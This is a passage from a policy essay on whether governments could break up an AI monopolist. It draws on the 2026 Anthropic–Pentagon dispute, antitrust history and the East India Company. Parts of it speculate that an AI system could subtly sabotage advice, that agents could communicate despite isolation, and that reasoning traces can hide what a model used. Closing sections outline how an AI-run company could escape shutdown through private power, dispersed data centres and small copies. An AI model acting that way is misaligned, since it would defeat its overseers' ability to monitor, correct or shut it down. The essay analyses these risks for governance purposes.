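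The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers. The replacements were models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Users can download open-weight models and run them themselves, so the developer cannot withdraw them. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals also started calling smaller companies. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected little trouble because it did not depend on any single supplier, according to Fortune (2026). Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

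Other parts of the government could do without Anthropic for most purposes, but they still wanted the best model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model that it offered for defending computer systems. Within days the White House was discussing how agencies could use it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already using it, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

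This limits what we can learn about break-ups from the dispute. An AI monopolist's rivals are weak by definition, so a government suing one would have fewer alternative suppliers than the Pentagon had in 2026. The main reply is that a government does not have to stop buying from a company it is suing to break up. AT&T carried military calls throughout its trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that Anthropic had no means to "access, alter, or shut down" the models it had already delivered to the military. A government that holds its own copies could keep using them while it sued the supplier.

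The reply works less well if the model itself is the problem. A telephone failure is obvious, but an AI system could give slightly worse advice on the lawsuit, or on the company's rivals, without anyone noticing. Holding a copy of the model would not help, since the copy would have the same aims. The government would need models from an unrelated developer before it sued.

Judges might also defer to the Pentagon if it opposed a break-up. Such deference could protect an AI company, although it hurt Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic challenged the supply chain label under two different laws. The California judge ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The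 court had already refused in April to suspend the label, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains.

### Who would bring the evidence

Past cases relied on people who volunteered information or left written evidence. Pure Oil's staff helped investigate Standard Oil, MCI took its complaints about AT&T to the Justice Department, and Microsoft employees had written down what they planned to do to Java. If AI systems did a company's work, it would have few employees who could leak a document or contradict an executive in court.

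Rivals and customers would remain, provided that people still ran them, but a customer whose purchasing software ran on the monopolist's model might never learn that it was overpaying. Staff at competing companies may also speak up. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their own names supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, even though both employers stood to take over Anthropic's military work. Former military leaders and 149 former judges also filed in support of Anthropic.

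Logs could replace some of the missing witnesses. AI agents can leave a record of every message they send, every file they open and much of the reasoning they write out. A complete log would be better than human memory, and investigators could search it for the day a company decided to cut off a rival. They could also run the same model again with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human witness. If the model offered a dealer worse terms only when the dealer also stocked a rival's product, that would be strong evidence that the rival's product was the reason.

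However, the company would control the logs. Google let its employees' chats be automatically deleted after 24 hours during years when it should have expected lawsuits. Judge Mehta wrote in the search case that he was taken aback by how far Google had gone to avoid leaving records, though he did not penalize it for doing so.

A law could deal with deletion by requiring companies to send copies of their AI systems' records to an outside custodian as the systems create them. American brokers must already keep their business messages for at least three years. Many traders got around the rule by using private phones, and regulators have fined their firms more than $2 billion. AI agents might also find private channels, as OpenAI's agents did when they communicated despite the company's attempt to isolate them.

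A model's written reasoning also does not always reveal why it did something. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Those models are now old, but a court would need evidence that newer models' reasoning was more reliable in this respect before treating it as testimony.

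Logs are therefore most useful for establishing what a company did, which is most of what a plaintiff must prove in a monopolization case. They are a poor substitute for a whistleblower who alerts the authorities, because someone outside the company would have to suspect a problem and have the legal power to inspect the logs.

### Money in the 2026 elections

A company can try to protect itself by influencing elections, which determine who appoints the attorney general and who sets the Justice Department's budget. Supporters of the AI industry did this mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. They spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

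Two networks with different views on AI regulation spent the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given it substantial support, but stipulated that its donations to an associated nonprofit must not pay for election campaigns.

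The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First backed him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries was spent on Bores. Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

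After that the networks became cautious. Shortly before the November election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to close general-election races, by Sledge's count. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

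The money was not necessarily wasted, because super PACs can influence Congress without winning close races, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites in 2026, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of Fairshake's power came from politicians' fear of becoming its next target, and that its losses have weakened that fear. Senators who have seen Fairshake fail may therefore worry less about voting for a break-up.

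The results are some evidence that voters can still outweigh a rich industry when they care about the issue, but weaker evidence that they could outweigh a single dominant company. In 2026, AI companies with different interests paid for opposing campaigns, whereas a monopolist might have no competitor rich enough to fund a campaign against it. The campaigns were also about regulation rather than break-ups. Most voters have an opinion about a data centre near their home, but far fewer have one about who should own an advertising exchange.

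### Would governments still listen to people?

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army and police, and they can make trouble by refusing to. If AI systems did this work instead, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Officials and companies could bring this about without any AI system seizing power, just by choosing AI wherever it was cheaper or better until people had little left to bargain with.

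In the United States, taxes on personal income and wages bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI systems took over most paid work and a few AI companies came to provide most federal revenue, an attorney general who wanted to divide one of those companies would be proposing to disrupt the government's main source of income on behalf of people who paid much less tax. The company could also use its money to shape news and entertainment, which might leave fewer people wanting a break-up. Kulveit and colleagues think such effects would reinforce one another.

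Pensioners are a counterexample. Most of them do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. Norway is another, since the state earns a great deal from oil and gas and could manage with less tax from its citizens, but it is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Other oil states are not, and a common explanation is that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Good institutions might survive AI in the same way.

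Neither example fully answers the argument. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and their governments depend on those workers. Norway needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and its army. No country has yet tried to keep a democracy going when the state needed hardly anyone's labour. People might also have their own AI systems to represent their interests, which would restore some of their bargaining power, but only if those systems worked for them and not for the company that supplied them.

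*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a theoretical argument and does not estimate how fast any of this would happen. The 2026 elections cannot test the argument, because most voters still had jobs that the economy needed. If the argument is even partly right, a break-up would be easier to win before AI replaced most labour than afterwards, so the slowness of antitrust cases would be a serious problem.

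### How long the cases took

| Case | Suit filed | Outcome on a break-up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Supreme Court orders it, May 1911 | 4 years 6 months |
| AT&T, first suit | January 1949 | Settlement without one, January 1956 | 7 years |
| IBM | January 1969 | Government drops the case, January 1982 | Almost 13 years |
| AT&T, second suit | November 1974 | Settlement with one, January 1982 | 7 years 2 months |
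| Microsoft | May 1998 | Settlement without one, November 2001 | 3 years 6 months |
| Google search | October 2020 | Trial judge refuses, September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| Meta | December 2020 | FTC loses at trial, November 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
| Google ad tech | January 2023 | Trial judge refuses, September 2026 | 3 years 7 months |

These times don't include the investigation before each suit or, for AT&T, the two years it took to break up the company. Appeals could still lengthen the cases against Google and Meta.

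IBM is the extreme example. It supplied roughly 70 percent of the country's general-purpose computers when the government sued in 1969, mostly machines that filled a room. The trial did not start until May 1975, and the government took almost three years to present its side. Meanwhile, Digital Equipment Corporation and others sold smaller computers to laboratories and offices that could not afford IBM's, and from 1977 companies such as Apple sold computers to households. IBM released its own personal computer in August 1981, with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Five months later Baxter dropped the case as "without merit". A plan to break up IBM as it was in 1969 would have done little about the companies that dominated computing next.

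The suit may still have had some effect. In 1969 IBM began charging separately for software it had previously included with its computers, which helped independent software companies. Historians disagree about how much the threat of a break-up influenced that decision.

The delay in the IBM case turned out not to matter much to IBM's customers, because new technology weakened the company before the case ended. The same could happen to an AI monopolist, and Judges Mehta and Brinkema both thought new AI products might help to weaken Google. But a company could also become much more powerful between the lawsuit and the ruling. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government sues an AI-run company that is one of several competitors and has 20 percent of the country's computing power. If the company doubles its computing power every year while everyone else's grows by half, it would have 25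 percent after one year, 51 percent after five years (about as long as the Google search case took) and 91 percent after 13 years.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how little time a court may have. Both of Anthropic's cases moved fast by legal standards, with rulings about five and a half and six and a half months after filing. But the company announced Mythos a month after filing, and officials who had just banned its products began asking for the new one. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Pentagon had moved nearly all its classified work elsewhere. Michael said that the leading company in the industry changes every month, "maybe every week". Winning in California didn't get Anthropic its old position back. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that a week after that win, Michael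 said the supply chain risk label still applied. A request for all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the other case was still pending in November.

Judges can act sooner. Section 4 of the Sherman Act allows a court to issue temporary orders before its final decision. In an AI case, the court could forbid a company from buying rivals or taking over more data centres until the trial ended. A faster trial is riskier, since Jackson's haste over the remedy helped undo the Microsoft break-up. Anthropic's cases went faster because the judges mostly reviewed government documents. But a break-up requires evidence about markets, costs and how to separate the business, and the company has a right to contest all of it.

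A temporary order would therefore do more than a faster trial to keep the facts from changing during the case. It could stop the company from becoming much harder to divide, though it would not guarantee a break-up. A judge would have to be willing to restrain the company before anyone had proved that it broke the law.

### A company with an army

Unlike Standard Oil and AT&T, the English East India Company could have resisted the police. It began in 1600 with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia, and from the 1750s it conquered much of India. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as Britain's own army, according to the historian William Dalrymple. The British state still gradually took control of the company, and in 1858 took over its territory and army.

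Parliament got its opportunity in 1772, when the company, in debt and short of cash, asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the following year, but also limited its dividends and made its directors show ministers their correspondence about Indian revenue and military affairs. In 1784 another Act put the company's political decisions under a government board.

The company also needed Parliament to renew its charter, usually every 20 years. When Parliament renewed the charter in 1813, it ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, except for tea. In 1833 it ended the monopoly on trade with China and told the company to close its commercial business. From then on the company governed India on Britain's behalf and paid its stockholders a fixed dividend out of Indian taxes.

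Political influence slowed this down. Many members of Parliament owned the company's stock or had made their fortunes in its service. In 1783 the company campaigned against a bill that would have put commissioners appointed by Parliament in control of the company. The House of Lords rejected the bill after King George III let it be known that he would consider anyone who supported it an enemy.

Most of the Indian soldiers in the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857. Britain sent its own troops to help suppress the revolt, and Parliament transferred the company's powers to the Crown the next year. The company objected in a petition written by one of its senior officials, the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Some of its European soldiers also protested, because the government had transferred them to the Crown's service without asking them or paying them a bounty. They did not fight for the company,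 and about 10,000 of them took a discharge and went home.

Parliament took away the company's trading monopoly in 1813 and 1833, while the company's army was still intact. The rebellion later destroyed much of that army, which may explain the timing of the final takeover. The army was in India, so it was little use against Parliament. The directors and most of the stockholders lived in Britain, where judges could imprison them and take their property. The officers were British subjects with families at home, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea route between the two countries.

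The takeover was a nationalisation, and it left Indians under the same kind of rule with a different owner. It still suggests that a state can overcome a company with its own force, though perhaps slowly, since the takeover came 85 years after the first loan.

An AI-controlled company with armed drones or robots would lack most of the weaknesses that Parliament used. These machines would have no families in London and no reason to prefer a discharge. The company might have no human directors to imprison and no need for a loan. To get the same hold over it, a state would have to find something else that the company needed and could not move out of reach.

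### Chips, electricity and data centres

Computing hardware is the most promising candidate. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it is easier to control than data or algorithms because large data centres are easy to detect, governments can deny people access to chips, chips can be counted, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the leading AI chips.

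Cutting off new chips works slowly, because the chips a company already owns will run for years. It also requires foreign governments to cooperate. Cutting off electricity works much faster. A large AI data centre uses as much power as a city, and a grid operator can disconnect it at a substation. Backup generators usually have enough fuel for only a day or two. Police can also enter the building and remove the machines.

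Local communities also have some control. The ballot measures of 2026 suggest that many would happily refuse a new data centre, but blocking one before construction is much easier than closing a site that hospitals and banks already use.

An AI-run company could try to escape this control. It could build its own gas turbines or buy a power station, so no grid operator could disconnect it. It could put data centres in several countries, and a host government that earned money from them might refuse to help. More efficient software would also let a model run on fewer chips. If a useful copy could run on a few ordinary computers, police would have to search for it much as they now search for stolen files. A copy that small could not run a large monopoly, but it could start again elsewhere.

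Shutting down a data centre also becomes harder as more people depend on it. If the data centres that housed the company's AI systems also ran payments, hospitals and the electricity grid, a government could hardly cut their power without harming its own citizens, and the company would know this. A break-up would be safer in this respect if the new owners had the skills, and an AI model they could trust, to keep the machines running.

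The control would fail completely if the company could resist the people sent to enforce it. The company could do this without an army of robots if police and soldiers used its own model to plan how to seize the computers that model ran on. Michael wanted several suppliers so that the Pentagon would always have a leading model. Having several suppliers would also help to keep physical control possible, provided that their models were really independent and that people could still disconnect a data centre without using any of them.
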